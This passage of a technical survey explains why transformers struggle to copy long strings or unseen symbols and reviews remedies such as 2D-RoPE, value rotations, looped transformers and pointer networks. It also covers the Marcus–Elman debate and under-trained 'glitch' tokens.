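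The failures on identical letters fit the pattern the theorem predicts, but they don't confirm that rounded addition is the cause, because models the theorem doesn't cover also failed. These include the RoPE and sinusoidal models and this ALiBi model, which calculated its penalties directly. The theorem also doesn't cover the earlier comparison model that never stopped on identical letters, because that model applied rotations to its queries and keys.

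The three RoPE models differed only in their random seeds, but the best scored about 68% and the other two less than 10%. This suggests that what a model learns depends partly on chance.

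## Changes that extend copying to longer strings

A network trained on short strings never learns to copy from as far back as longer strings require. Researchers have tried to solve this by changing how the network represents position, adding labels to the text, running the network for longer on longer strings, and changing the training data. Two positional encodings from 2026, 2D-RoPE and value rotations, have produced the largest gains in copying.

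### Arranging text in rows and columns

Wen and colleagues designed 2D-RoPE so that the source and the copy line up like two rows of a table. Each token has a row number and a column number instead of a single position. The first token is at row 0, column 0. Each later token is one column further along, unless it follows a line break, in which case it starts the next row at column 0.

For the string "badce", suppose that one marker stands before the source, a line break follows it, and two markers stand before the copy.

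| | Col. 0 | Col. 1 | Col. 2 | Col. 3 | Col. 4 | Col. 5 | Col. 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 0 | marker | b | a | d | c | e | line break |
| Row 1 | marker | marker | b | a | d | c | e |

The next token to write is always directly above the latest token. For example, b is above the second marker, a is above the copied b, and the line break above the final e can signal the end. The same rule works whether the string has 14 letters or 14,000. With a different number of markers, the next token is a fixed number of columns to one side, and the network can learn that offset instead.

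RoPE rotates each query and key according to a single position, while 2D-RoPE splits each one in half and rotates one half according to the token's row and the other according to its column. The attention score between two tokens therefore depends on how many rows and columns separate them. A single attention layer can learn to attend one row up, whatever the length of the string.

Wen and colleagues prove that a one-layer transformer with 2D-RoPE can copy long binary strings. In their construction, every token has the same query and the same key before rotation, so the attention score depends only on position. The rotations line up perfectly for the right token, which gives it the highest score. A wrong token is in a different row or column, so at least some of its rotations don't line up. The proof chooses the rotation speeds at random, which makes it very unlikely that all the rotations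 line up again for a wrong token farther away.

The construction works for strings of up to ρ^(d/12) symbols, where d is the number of dimensions that the encoding rotates and ρ is the limit on the size of the weights. With d = 120, this maximum length grows as ρ^10, whereas for the two-layer construction with ordinary RoPE it grows slightly more slowly than ρ^2.

A second theorem concerns training. If the limit on the weights is large enough, a one-layer network that minimises the expected loss on strings of up to L symbols will, with high probability, copy all strings of up to L^(√d/2) symbols. With d = 144, the exponent is 6. This is stronger than showing that suitable weights exist, but it assumes that training finds the best possible weights. It also covers only one-layer networks and layouts like the one above, where the right token is in exactly the same column.

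In the experiments, small models were trained on binary strings of 1 to 100 symbols, in which one symbol made up 5% to 95% of the string on average. One-layer models copied perfectly up to about 1,000 times the training length, or roughly 100,000 symbols, and 12-layer models up to about 100 times. The one-layer models had room for 260,000 tokens, including the copy, and the 12-layer models for 26,000, so these figures may reflect the limits of the tests rather than of the models.

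Each result covers eight training runs, with ten strings per run in each length range. A model that failed on 1% of strings would still have a 45% chance of copying all 80, so a perfect score doesn't rule out occasional errors. The long test strings also always contained both symbols, so they didn't include the case where stopping is hardest, a long string of one repeated symbol.

### Text without line breaks

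2D-RoPE needs a line break between the source and the copy. Without one, both are in the same row and the encoding works almost like ordinary RoPE. When Wen and colleagues replaced the line break with an asterisk, 2D-RoPE showed little or no ability to copy strings longer than those in training.

If the source has m lines, each line of the copy is m rows below the original, so the distance again depends on the input. The experiments put the whole source on one line, so they don't show how well 2D-RoPE handles longer documents.

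Wen and colleagues also built a version called Auto-2D-RoPE, which learns its own coordinates. In each layer, a linear map turns a token's vector into two numbers that determine how the coordinates change at that token. The network combines these changes from left to right to get each token's coordinates. It can learn to move one column along for an ordinary symbol and to start a new row for a separator, whatever the separator is. Auto-2D-RoPE still copied strings longer than those in training when the asterisk replaced the line break.

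The 12-layer version of Auto-2D-RoPE trained for 30,000 steps, compared with 10,000 for the version with fixed rules. Wen and colleagues leave scaling it up to practical language models for future work.

### Language models with 2D-RoPE

Wen and colleagues tested 2D-RoPE in language models by substituting it for RoPE in the models from the previous section, which had been trained on ordinary text and then on copying strings of up to about 1,000 symbols. They also tested a hybrid that alternated RoPE and 2D-RoPE layers. The table shows the percentage of unbalanced binary strings that some of the models copied exactly.

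| Encoding | Parameters | Tokens of ordinary text | 1,000 symbols | 2,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoPE | 1.4 billion | 28 billion | 99.6 | 26.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Hybrid | 1.4 billion | 28 billion | 100.0 | 73.6 | 3.6 | 0.0 |
| 2D-RoPE | 1.4 billion | 28 billion | 100.0 | 100.0 | 92.0 | 61.8 |
| 2D-RoPE | 730 million | 100 billion | 100.0 | 96.3 | 72.8 | 15.8 |
| 2D-RoPE | 730 million | 15 billion | 99.4 | 74.6 | 12.8 | 0.0 |
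| 2D-RoPE | 350 million | 7 billion | 97.4 | 69.2 | 33.4 | 2.4 |

2D-RoPE clearly helps language models copy longer strings, but much less than it helps models trained only on copying. The best language model in the table fails on more than a third of strings at eight times the training length, while the 12-layer models still copied perfectly at about 100 times. Training on more ordinary text improved the 730-million-parameter model, so exposure to ordinary text can't fully explain the gap.

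The learning rate in the copying stage, which controls the size of each training update, also matters. When Wen and colleagues doubled it, the largest 2D-RoPE model copied 99% of 8,000-symbol strings, while its average score on common-sense and language tests fell from 46.8 to 45.9. The same change lowered the RoPE model's average from 45.9 to 36.8, and that model still copied none of the 4,000-symbol strings.

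The results on strings made by repeated doubling are less reliable, because the paper gives two conflicting sets of scores. At 4,000 symbols, the largest 2D-RoPE model scores 92.6% in one table and 26.6% in another, with the same training settings. The RoPE models score at most 1.1% at this length, so 2D-RoPE does better in both tables, but how much better is unclear.

2D-RoPE had little effect on ordinary language tasks. At the standard learning rate, the average test scores of the 2D-RoPE and RoPE models differed by at most 1.2 points, and 2D-RoPE was ahead in three of the four comparisons. Among models trained on 100 billion tokens, 2D-RoPE had slightly lower loss on the training text and slightly higher loss on text from another collection.

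2D-RoPE also helped with a more practical task, turning a comma-separated list of numbers into a Python list. After training on lists of 50 to 150 numbers, a 350-million-parameter model with 2D-RoPE converted lists up to three times as long without error. The hybrid handled similar lengths but less accurately, and the RoPE model handled only slightly longer lists than those in training.

### Storing positions as remainders

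RoPE helps little in a run of identical letters, because it changes only the attention weights and the letters all have the same value vector. Guo and colleagues therefore rotate the value vectors, an operation they take from a 2025 blog post by Jianlin Su. Value rotations need markers at the start of the source and the copy, but they don't need a line break.

Each head has a period q. Let R stand for a rotation by 1/q of a full turn, and let wₜⱼ be the weight that the token at position t gives to the token at position j. The head's output is

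Rᵗ Σⱼ wₜⱼ R⁻ʲ vⱼ

If all the weight is on one token j, the output is its value vⱼ rotated by t − j steps. Since q steps make a full turn, the angle gives only the remainder when the token's distance, t − j, is divided by q.

Guo and colleagues' construction uses the numbering method from the previous section but stores each token's number, called its offset, as a set of remainders. After the model has written k letters, the second layer looks for the source token with offset k + 1, which is the next letter or, if the copy is complete, the end-of-input marker.

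Suppose that there are two heads, with periods 5 and 7, and that the network has written 11 letters. It needs the token with offset 12, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5 and 5 when divided by 7. Apart from scaling and rounding, the score for a token with offset x is

[cos(2π(x − 12)/5) − 1] + [cos(2π(x − 12)/7) − 1]

Each bracket is zero if the remainders match and negative if they don't.

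| Offset | Remainder for 5 | Remainder for 7 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| 13 | 3 | 6 | −1.07 |
| 17 | 2 | 3 | −1.22 |
| 19 | 4 | 5 | −1.81 |
| 27 | 2 | 6 | −0.38 |
| 47 | 2 | 5 | 0 |

Offset 17 matches only for period 5 and offset 19 only for period 7, so the network can reject both. Offset 47 differs from offset 12 by 35, which is a multiple of both 5 and 7, so it matches for both periods and the network can't tell it apart from offset 12.

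By the Chinese remainder theorem, if no two periods share a common factor, two offsets have the same remainders only if they differ by a multiple of the product of the periods. Periods 5 and 7 therefore distinguish 35 offsets. Adding 11 raises the number to 385, and adding 13 raises it to 5,005. The seven primes from 2 to 17 distinguish 510,510 offsets.

This method needs very little numerical precision. With a period of 17, neighbouring angles are 21 degrees apart, whereas the two-layer RoPE construction had to distinguish ratios of 1.466 and 1.467. Guo and colleagues prove that a two-layer network with value rotations can copy every string up to a chosen maximum length N and stop correctly, however repetitive the string is. The number of heads grows in proportion to log N / log log N, and the number of bits per stored number grows in proportion to log log N. The proof assumes the network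 has exact remainders for every position, which small repeating counters can supply.

### How far value rotations worked

Guo and colleagues trained a two-layer model with periods 5, 7, 11 and 13 on strings of 1 to 2,000 letters. It had a third of the layers and half the width of their models with standard encodings. The models from all three training runs copied every test string of up to 2,000 letters perfectly, including strings of identical letters, on which no standard encoding had averaged more than 26% accuracy near that length.

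For lengths from 2,008 to 5,000, the models copied on average 98.0% of random strings, 99.6% of strings with long runs and 99.8% of strings of identical letters. On random strings, however, two of the three runs fell below 50% at one or more lengths.

Accuracy collapsed once strings were slightly longer than the product of the periods. At 5,008 letters, the models copied 0.35% of random strings and 25% of strings with long runs. From 5,008 to 10,000 letters, average accuracy was below 0.1% on both kinds.

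This is because, in a string of 5,008 letters, the first three letters have the same remainders as the last three, and the fourth has the same remainders as the end-of-input marker. Confusing two letters usually produces the wrong letter in a random string but does no harm in a string of identical letters, where only confusion with the marker can cause an error. At 5,008 letters, the three runs copied 73%, 91% and 3% of identical-letter strings. Failure at this length is good evidence that the trained models used the remainders, since nothing in the training data would have made 5,005 special.

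Researchers can therefore also raise the limit by changing the model's design. A fifth head with period 17 would raise the product of the periods to 85,085. A model trained on 2,000 letters might still not learn to copy strings that long, because training must also produce a retrieval rule that works for all the new combinations of remainders.

To check whether the choice of periods was enough, Guo and colleagues trained a control model that applied the same rotations to the queries and keys instead of the values. It trained for longer but didn't copy a single 2,000-letter string correctly. On random strings of that length, it predicted only 5.2% of the letters, barely better than the 3.8% expected from guessing. Rotating the values was therefore essential in this design. But the control never learned the task even within its training range, so its failure doesn't prove that query and key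 rotations could never use the remainders, and Guo and colleagues leave that question open.

Value rotations have less support than 2D-RoPE as a change to practical language models. The experiments used small networks that learned only to copy. Rotating the value vectors could interfere with other tasks, which depend on the content of those vectors. Guo and colleagues say this still needs testing, as does training with a mixture of value rotations and RoPE.

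### Randomised positions

Another approach is to train the model on the position numbers it will need for longer strings. *Randomized Positional Encodings Boost Length Generalization of Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2023) proposes drawing position numbers at random for each training example, from a range larger than any test string will need, and assigning them to the tokens in increasing order.

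For example, "badce", its copy and the markers make up 13 tokens. Their positions would normally be 0 to 12, but with this method they might be 3, 8, 9, 14, 20 and so on, up to 100. Training on short strings then covers all the position numbers that a longer string will use. The method adds no tokens to the input.

However, the numerical distance between a source letter and its copy now varies at random, even within one string. A head can no longer find the next letter by looking back a fixed distance, so it has to use the order of the positions or match letters. Training every position also isn't enough, since Zhou, Bradley and colleagues' models failed to copy longer two-symbol strings even though every position vector had been trained.

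The benefit of randomised positions also depends on the position encoding used with them. In *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly*, Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2024) found that they greatly improved addition with one encoding and made it worse with another.

### Labels in the text

Index hints are labels that mark a symbol's position, like the letters that Zhou, Bradley and colleagues put before digits in their addition task. In an example from Zhou, Alon and colleagues, 42 + 39 = 81 becomes a4b2 + a3b9 = a8b1. Index hints also work for copying. If the source "bbb" becomes "1b2b3b", the network can write the label 2, find it in the source and copy the letter after it. Each label occurs only once in the source, so an induction head can find the right place however often the letters repeat.

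The labels double the length of both the source and the copy. They also move part of the task outside the network, because the program that prepares the input has to number the letters. If the network had to add the labels to an ordinary string itself, it would first have to copy that string without labels.

Labels that were absent from training can cause problems too. If the training strings have at most ten letters and are always numbered from 1, the network is never trained on labels 11 to 14, which it needs for a 14-letter string. Zhou, Alon and colleagues avoided this by starting at a random place in an ordered list of 102 labels. Training on numbers of up to 40 digits could then cover all the labels, but the length of the list still limits how many digits can have different labels.

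*Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers*, by Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026), removes this limit by letting the set of labels grow. According to Guo and colleagues, these labels, called "signposts", overcome barriers to copying and retrieval when a model writes out its reasoning. This fits Huang and colleagues' finding that C-RASP programs can copy strings in which every symbol is different, but not arbitrary strings over a fixed alphabet. Signposts give the network a sequence of different symbols to follow even when the original text repeats.

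With signposts added to the input, the network no longer has to deal with unfamiliar positions, but its input is longer and its vocabulary larger. It must also handle every signpost correctly, so unless training covers them all, copying longer strings depends on generalising to unseen signposts.

### Repeating the same layers

A standard transformer has the same number of layers for every string. Fan, Du and colleagues (2025) instead let the amount of computation grow with the input in *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization*. A looped transformer applies one block of layers again and again. If H₀ contains the token embeddings and Hₜ is the result after t passes, then

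Hₜ = Block(Hₜ₋₁ + H₀)

Adding H₀ each time keeps the original input available. The number of parameters stays the same however many passes the network makes.

Such a network could copy a string with a simple rule that moves every source symbol one place to the right on each pass. After about L passes, the whole string has reached the place where the copy belongs. Each token only draws on its neighbour, so the network never needs to calculate a distance that depends on the string's length, but it does need to make the right number of passes.

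Kuo, Chayti and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping*, compared four ways of choosing the number of passes during training. They used a block of three layers with no positional encoding, trained it on strings of fewer than 20 symbols and tested it on strings of 20 to 60. One method used 20 passes for every string, another used as many passes as the string had symbols (n), and a third used a random number within five of n.

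The fourth method learned when to stop. After each pass, a small extra layer calculated the probability of stopping there. Training sampled a stopping point from these probabilities, measured the error there, and made stopping points with low errors more likely. At test time, the model used the most probable stopping point within 30 passes.

The table shows the average percentage of strings copied exactly, including the end marker, over 18 training runs for each method. The middle column uses each method's own rule for stopping. The next column counts a string as correct if the model produced the right copy after any number of passes up to n + 2. This isn't possible in practice, because choosing the right pass requires knowing the correct answer. The last column gives the standard deviation of the second score across runs, in percentage points.

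| Passes during training | Own stopping rule | Best number of passes | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 33.0 | 62.3 | 27.7 |
| n | 43.8 | 68.7 | 13.2 |
| n ± 5 | 54.4 | 55.9 | 8.5 |
| learned | 41.3 | 43.2 | 2.7 |

Models trained with exactly n passes often produced the correct copy at some point but failed to stop there. Randomly varying the number of passes during training nearly eliminated this problem and gave the best practical result, although the models were less likely to produce the correct copy at all. Learned stopping gave the most consistent results across runs but the lowest score with the best number of passes. Its limit of 30 passes at test time can't fully explain the low score, which rose by only two points when the model could use up to n + 2 passes.

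Kuo and colleagues suggest that training with several nearby numbers of passes teaches the network to keep its answer stable from one pass to the next. That makes the exact stopping point less important, but a rule that fails on long strings can be just as stable as one that works. This training may also discourage the simple shifting rule, which would move the symbols too far on extra passes. Learned stopping gave the best results by both measures on three other tasks, including addition, so its weakness on copying doesn't extend to those tasks.

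Looping takes a lot of computation for long strings. With n passes, a string of 60 symbols goes through the equivalent of 180 layers, and doubling the length doubles the number of passes and increases the work in each one. Learned stopping doesn't save training time. All four methods took about two and a half hours for 50,000 training steps, because even the one with the fewest passes averaged almost 19 per batch.

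### Changing the training data

Training on varied strings can prevent a network from relying on matching alone. Wen and colleagues used unbalanced strings, many of which were too repetitive for short matches to work, and Guo and colleagues varied the average run length from 1 to 301 letters. With standard encodings, however, the unbalanced strings helped only within the range of training lengths.

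Guo and colleagues' results also show that varied data can't make up for an unsuitable encoding. They trained models with standard encodings and models with value rotations on the same mixture of strings, but only those with value rotations learned to stop reliably after long runs.

The most direct remedy is to train on longer strings. A short-to-long curriculum adds them gradually, as the network learns to copy shorter ones. This may make long strings easier to learn, but performance can still collapse beyond the longest training length, as it did for Lindqvist and Orvieto's transformer after training on longer passages. A test of length generalisation therefore has to use strings longer than any in the curriculum.

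In self-training, a model solves problems slightly harder than those it has trained on, then trains on its own answers in the next round. *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (Lee, Cai and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to longer problems. It is less useful for copying, because the correct answer is the source string and a short program can generate as many correct examples as needed, at any length. Self-training is more useful when correct answers are hard to obtain, although mistakes can build up if the model trains on its own wrong answers.

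### Differences between training runs

Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2024) trained ten models to do addition on the same data in the same order, changing only the random initial weights. All ten were perfect on numbers of the lengths seen in training, but their accuracy on longer numbers varied widely. Changing only the order of the training data also had a large effect.

Kuo and colleagues found similar variation between runs in looped transformers learning addition. It remained when they kept either the initial weights or the data order the same across runs, so neither source of randomness was solely responsible. In the copying test, the standard deviation was 27.7 points for models trained with 20 passes, so a single run would be weak evidence of how well the method works.

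Value rotations gave more consistent results. In Guo and colleagues' three runs, average accuracy on random strings of 2,008 to 5,000 letters was 95.9%, 98.3% and 99.6%. Beyond 5,005 letters, where the remainders no longer identify each position, the runs again differed greatly on strings of identical letters, averaging 42%, 12% and 2%.

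## Why a symbol absent from training is hard to copy

The changes in the previous section help a network find the right place in a longer string. The network must also represent the letter at that place and write it out. It can fail to do this even in a string of five letters if the letter was absent from training.

### What happens to an unseen letter

Suppose a transformer has been trained on strings of the letters a to e. Its vocabulary also includes f and g, but no training string contained them. It now has to copy "bfade".

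The f enters the network as a vector of arbitrary numbers, but attention may still locate it. A head that attends by position doesn't depend on which letter is there, and an induction head only has to match the familiar b before it.

The next lookup is harder because, after writing f, a matching network has to match f's untrained vector with itself to find the token that followed f in the source. The identity-like weights in Song and colleagues' model would do this for any vector, but training shapes such weights using only the vectors of familiar tokens, so they may treat other vectors differently. An unseen f can therefore cause errors on both the f and the a after it.

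Writing the f is harder still. Let uᵥ be the output row for token v, and h the network's final vector. In basic gradient descent, each training prediction changes uᵥ by

−η(pᵥ − cᵥ)h

where η is the learning rate, pᵥ is the probability that the network gave to v, and cᵥ is 1 if v was the right answer and 0 if not. When a familiar letter is the right answer, its row moves towards h. The letter f is never the right answer, so every change to its row is −ηp_f h, which moves it away from the vectors that the network produces. These changes get smaller as p_f falls, but they never reverse.

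The rows for f and g change in similar ways during training, so they tend to become more alike, especially with weight decay, which shrinks their random starting values. A network might then have trouble choosing between f and g even if it could tell that the next letter should be an unseen one.

If the network has separate tables for input and output, the input row for f keeps its random initial values, apart from any weight decay. If it uses one table for both, updates on the output side also change f's input vector.

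### Marcus's even and odd numbers

The argument that neural networks cannot extend copying to new symbols is older than the transformer. Marcus (1998), in *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism*, trained networks to repeat ten-digit binary numbers. Each network had ten input units, one layer of ten hidden units and ten output units. A network trained on all 1,024 numbers copied them correctly, but one trained on only the even numbers, which end in 0, gave odd numbers a final 0 as well. Changing the learning rate, the number of hidden units or layers, or the order of the examples didn't help.

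Marcus's *Relations between Variables* (2003), a chapter of *The Algebraic Mind*, uses a four-digit version of the copying task. The training examples are numbers such as 1010, 0100 and 1110, each paired with itself, and the test input is 1111. People usually answer 1111, while the network generally answers 1110.

The reason lies in back-propagation, the standard method for adjusting a network's weights:

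1. The fourth input unit was 0 in every training example. The change to a weight is proportional to the activation of the unit it leads from, so the weights leading from this unit kept their random starting values.
2. The fourth output unit had a target of 0 in every example. In these networks, each weight leading into an output unit changes by the learning rate × (target − output) × output × (1 − output) × the activation of the sending unit. With a target of 0, an output of 0.5, a fully active sending unit and a learning rate of 0.1, the change is −0.0125. It is never positive, so the unit learns to stay near 0.
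3. The first three output units learned to copy their digits, but the formula for the fourth unit doesn't include their targets or outputs. What they learned about copying therefore doesn't carry over to it.
4. Given 1111, the network copies the first three digits. The fourth input unit sends its signal through untrained weights to an output unit that has learned to stay off, and the result is 1110.

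The output units share the hidden layer, and training the first three units may improve that layer. But Marcus points out that each output unit still has to learn its own connections to it. The final 1 is like the letter f, because the network has learned nothing about it as an input and has learned not to produce it as an output.

Marcus accepts that 1110 is a reasonable inference from the training data, in which the last digit was never 1, but argues that people generalise differently, so such networks are poor models of human thinking. In a copying test, the researcher has fixed the rule in advance, so 1110 is wrong.

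Training on more symbols doesn't solve the problem in these networks. Marcus also trained a recurrent network, with one unit for each word, on sentences such as "a rose is a rose" and "a tulip is a tulip". Given "a blicket is a", it sometimes predicted "rose" or "tulip" and sometimes predicted no word strongly, depending on its random starting weights. Marcus argues that training on 999 different words would not help with the thousandth, because that word would still have its own untrained units.

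### Input coding and earlier training

Elman, who designed the recurrent network in the "blicket" test, replied in *Generalization, simple recurrent networks, and the emergence of structure* (1998) that such failures are to be expected, just as cats raised without seeing horizontal stripes don't develop neurons that respond to them. A person in an experiment can draw on years of experience with the features of a new word, while the network has usually had no training outside the experiment. Elman also notes that giving each word its own unit is a choice, which researchers sometimes make to keep the task difficult. A distributed code, which represents each word by a pattern over many units, can let a new word share features with familiar ones.

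How symbols are coded affects whether a network can copy new ones. Marcus describes a network with one input unit and one output unit, whose activations can take any value. If the connection between them has a weight of 1, the network copies every number, and it can learn this from a few examples. Because the same weight applies to every input, the network treats new numbers like familiar ones, but it also can't learn arbitrary pairings, such as people and their phone numbers.

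A distributed code helps the network copy a new symbol only if training has covered the features that symbol needs. The binary numbers already have a distributed code, and 1111 shares three of its four digits with 1110. The network copies those three correctly but fails on the last digit, which never varied in training. *Constituent similarity and systematicity* argues more broadly that giving similar items similar codes before learning starts can't account for this kind of generalisation in all cases.

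Marcus also tested whether earlier training on another task helps. One network first learned to invert all 16 four-digit binary numbers, changing each 0 to 1 and each 1 to 0, and then learned to copy the even ones. It still failed to copy 1111, even though its fourth input and output units had each taken both values during the inversion task.

This was a tiny network with one earlier task, so it is weak evidence about the effect of training on billions of words. Boix-Adserà and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 to distinguish patterns of the form "αβα" from "αββ", where any two different symbols can replace α and β. The pretrained model did better than one trained from random weights. Some of its attention heads had weight matrices with unusually large values along the diagonal, which made them partly resemble the identity matrix. Boix-Adserà and colleagues suggest that this may explain the advantage.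 The result supports Elman's point about experience, but the model only had to produce a label, which is easier than producing a new symbol.

Pretraining doesn't always help. *Training Neural Networks to Encode Symbols Enables Combinatorial Generalization* (Vankov and Bowers, 2019) trained image networks to pick the odd one out of three coloured shapes. Green shapes appeared in training but were never the odd one out. When a green shape was the right answer in the test, a network pretrained on a large collection of photographs scored 24%, below the 33% expected from guessing. The network could presumably recognise green, but it may have learned that green shapes were never the answer, much as Marcus's network learned never to end a number with 1.

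### Known symbols in new places

A string can also be new because familiar letters occur in unfamiliar places. Suppose a network has trained on the letters a to e, but never on a string that starts with e. Then "ebadc" is a new combination, even though e has a trained embedding and has often been the correct output.

Elman considers this the more important kind of generalisation and tested it with a network that predicts the next word. Its 1,000 training sentences used "boy" as a subject but never as an object. After 5,000 training steps, the network still gave "boy" a low probability after "the girl talks to". After 10,000 steps, it predicted "boy" as a possible object, because the word had appeared in the same contexts as other words for people.

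Marcus replies that this task has many acceptable answers, so the network only needs to put "boy" in the right category. Copying has only one, so knowing the word's category isn't enough. A network that has learned that "boy" and "girl" behave alike may be more likely to confuse them when it has to repeat one.

Psychologists had a related dispute over serial recall, in which a person reads a list of letters and repeats it in order. Botvinick and Plaut published a recurrent network for this task in 2006. According to Vankov and Bowers, it repeated six-letter lists correctly about half the time, as people do, and could recall lists it had not been trained on. However, its training had included every letter in every position.

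Bowers, Damian and Davis (2009) argued in *A Fundamental Limitation of the Conjunctive Codes Learned in PDP Models* that the network had learned a separate code for each combination of letter and position. It represented an A in first place differently from an A in second place, so learning one helped little with the other. When they excluded certain letters from certain positions in training, the network did poorly on lists with those letters in those positions. Many other models of short-term memory use one code for each letter and link it temporarily to a position, so a familiar letter in a new position causes no special difficulty.

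The combined codes also have an advantage, because the network learns associations between them and so, like people, recalls lists better when neighbouring letters often occur together. Bowers and colleagues found that the network was too sensitive to such patterns. A modified version did better but still failed in important respects.

Botvinick and Plaut replied that people would also fail after similar training, which would make the limitation a strength in a model of human memory. Their *Postscript* concludes that the criticism does little to challenge the model. Their claim about people is hard to test with letters, because readers have seen every letter in many positions. Even if they are right about human memory, a network whose task is to copy any list has failed if it can't repeat a familiar letter in a new position.

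The LSTM, a more modern recurrent network, had similar trouble. Vankov and Bowers gave one three words, each with a role such as subject or verb, and then asked for the word in one of the roles. In training, one word, such as "dog", never appeared in a particular role. On tests that gave the word this role, the LSTM was right 30% of the time, while picking one of the three words at random would have scored at least 33%. An untrained output can't explain the failure, because the LSTM had often produced "dog" as an answer in other roles. Training the network to also write out a symbolic description of the sentence raised its score to 74%.

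A transformer should handle new combinations better, because it uses the same embedding for a letter in every position and can find the letter by matching. An unseen letter is still a problem for both kinds of network.

### Why larger embeddings can make copying harder

Marcus's argument about separate output units doesn't fully apply to a transformer that uses one embedding table for input and output. If such a network passed each symbol's vector through unchanged, the symbol's own row in the table would usually have the highest dot product with that vector, even if the symbol never appeared in training. Weights that copy new symbols therefore exist, but training may not find them.

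Boix-Adserà and colleagues studied this in the simplest possible task, in which the network sees one symbol and has to output it. It might train on A, B and C and then have to copy D. They prove that, as the number of dimensions in the embeddings grows, the rate at which the loss on an unseen symbol falls at the start of training approaches zero. The theorem makes several assumptions:

- The network has a single layer of attention heads and no other layers, and it uses the same embedding table for input and output.
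- The input is one symbol long, so attention has only one place to look and finding the symbol is not part of the task.
- The learning rates keep the initial fall in the training loss bounded as the embeddings grow.

The proof follows the matrix M that carries a symbol's vector to the output. If eₓ is the embedding of the input symbol, the score for token v is eᵥᵀMeₓ. Early training changes M roughly in the directions given by the products eᵢeᵢᵀ, one for each training symbol i. If these products are added with equal weight, the unseen symbol f gains

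Σᵢ (eᵢ·e_f)²

in its own score. Large random vectors are nearly at right angles to each other, so the sum is close to zero when there are few training symbols.

Each term in the sum averages 1/d for random d-dimensional vectors of length 1. The table gives the average gain in a symbol's own score and leaves out the changes that lower the scores of wrong answers.

| Training symbols | Dimensions | Gain for a training symbol | Gain for an unseen symbol |
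|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 100 | 1.04 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 1.004 | 0.005 |
| 500 | 1,000 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

With five training symbols and 1,000 dimensions, f gains only 0.005 when it is the input. Two random vectors with this many dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.03, positive or negative, so at least one of the training symbols will usually gain more than f does. The network has learned to pass on the vectors of its training symbols, and those vectors provide almost no information about how to treat a vector that points in a new direction.

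The theorem doesn't cover deeper networks, and it covers only the start of training, so the loss on unseen symbols might still fall later. But Boix-Adserà and colleagues also trained transformers on the task and found that they copied unseen symbols less well as the embedding dimension grew. Adding one trainable parameter to each head, which made it easy to pass a vector through unchanged, corrected the failure. This supports their explanation, because the change addresses the step they identified in the proof as the problem.

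### More varied training symbols

The last row of the table suggests that training on more symbols can reduce the problem. With 500 training symbols in 1,000 dimensions, the unseen symbol gains 0.5, far more than the chance similarities. The training symbols cover many more directions, so a rule that works for all of them is more likely to work for a new one. The calculation is only a rough guide to early training, but it shows why the number of symbols relative to the embedding size matters.

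The proof by Boix-Adserà and colleagues for tasks whose answer is a number, such as deciding whether two symbols are the same, includes a bound on the error. With high probability, the error on unseen symbols is at most

C√(log(1/δ)/n) + C√(1/ρ)

Here n is the number of training examples, δ controls the chance that the bound fails, and C is a constant that depends on the task. The diversity ρ is 1 divided by the highest probability that any one symbol fills a variable place in an example.

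If the symbols are five equally common letters, each letter occurs in two fifths of the pairs of different letters, so ρ is 2.5. With 1,000 equally common symbols, ρ is 500, and the second term is about 14 times smaller. Adding examples with the same five letters reduces only the first term.

Varied data can help a transformer because attention compares the symbols in an input with each other. This comparison can distinguish a matching pair such as AA from a non-matching pair such as BC, whatever the letters are. A plain fully connected network has no such comparison built in, so it treats an unseen pair such as DD as unrelated to both AA and BC, because DD shares no symbol with either of them in any position. Boix-Adserà and colleagues prove that these networks fail on unseen symbols no matter how much training data they get, which confirms part of Marcus's criticism.

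The proof for transformers covers a very wide one-layer network in which only the final layer learns. In experiments, Boix-Adserà and colleagues used short programs that assign values to variables and print one of them. Transformers handled unseen names better as the training set grew, including when the answer was itself a symbol. That doesn't contradict the theorem on copying, which concerns a simpler network at the start of training. The transformers still needed a very large number of examples for such a simple task.

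### Tokens that language models cannot repeat

Deployed language models have vocabulary entries much like the f in "bfade". A famous one is "SolidGoldMagikarp", a Reddit username that became a single token in GPT-2's vocabulary. Land and Bartolo's paper on finding such tokens, *Fishing for Magikarp*, is named after it. The username was common enough in the text used to build the tokeniser, but it rarely or never appeared in the training data of models that used the same vocabulary.

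Their method has three steps:

1. They examine the tokeniser for special tokens and for tokens that ordinary text can't produce.
2. They compare each token's output row with the rows of tokens that are known to be unused. Since training changes the rows of all absent tokens in similar ways, a row that resembles these is suspicious. For models with separate input and output tables, the size of the input row can also be a sign, because weight decay may have shrunk it.
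3. They ask the model to repeat the most suspicious 2% of tokens, using several prompts. If the model never gives the right token a probability of at least 1%, they count it as confirmed.

The last step tests whether the model can copy a string of one token. At the typical rate, this test confirms 100 to 1,000 tokens in a vocabulary of 100,000. The true number may be higher, because the test covers only the tokens that the method selected.

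The model receives "SolidGoldMagikarp" as one token. If that token was absent from training, its embedding contains no information about which letters it stands for, so the model can't avoid the problem by spelling the word with other tokens. The same text broken into familiar pieces would be much easier to copy.

Newer models have such tokens too. Gemma 3's reserved tokens are an extreme case, because they are meant to stay unused until a developer gives them a purpose. Ordinary text seldom contains these tokens, so they cause few everyday copying errors. They matter more to developers who use them to add new symbols to an existing model.

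## Ways to let a model copy new symbols

Even when attention finds an unseen letter in the source, the network's output table may have no usable row for producing it. Some methods avoid the table by letting the network output a position in the source instead of a symbol. Others keep the table but change how the network builds its embeddings or passes them on.

### Pointing at the source

Vinyals, Fortunato and Jaitly (2015), in *Pointer Networks*, used the attention weights on the source tokens directly as output probabilities. If the network has to copy "bfade" and puts most of its weight on the second letter, it outputs "position 2", and a lookup finds that this letter is f. The network needs no output row for f, because the possible answers are the positions in the input. They designed it for problems such as sorting, where the answer consists of items from the input and the number of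 items varies.

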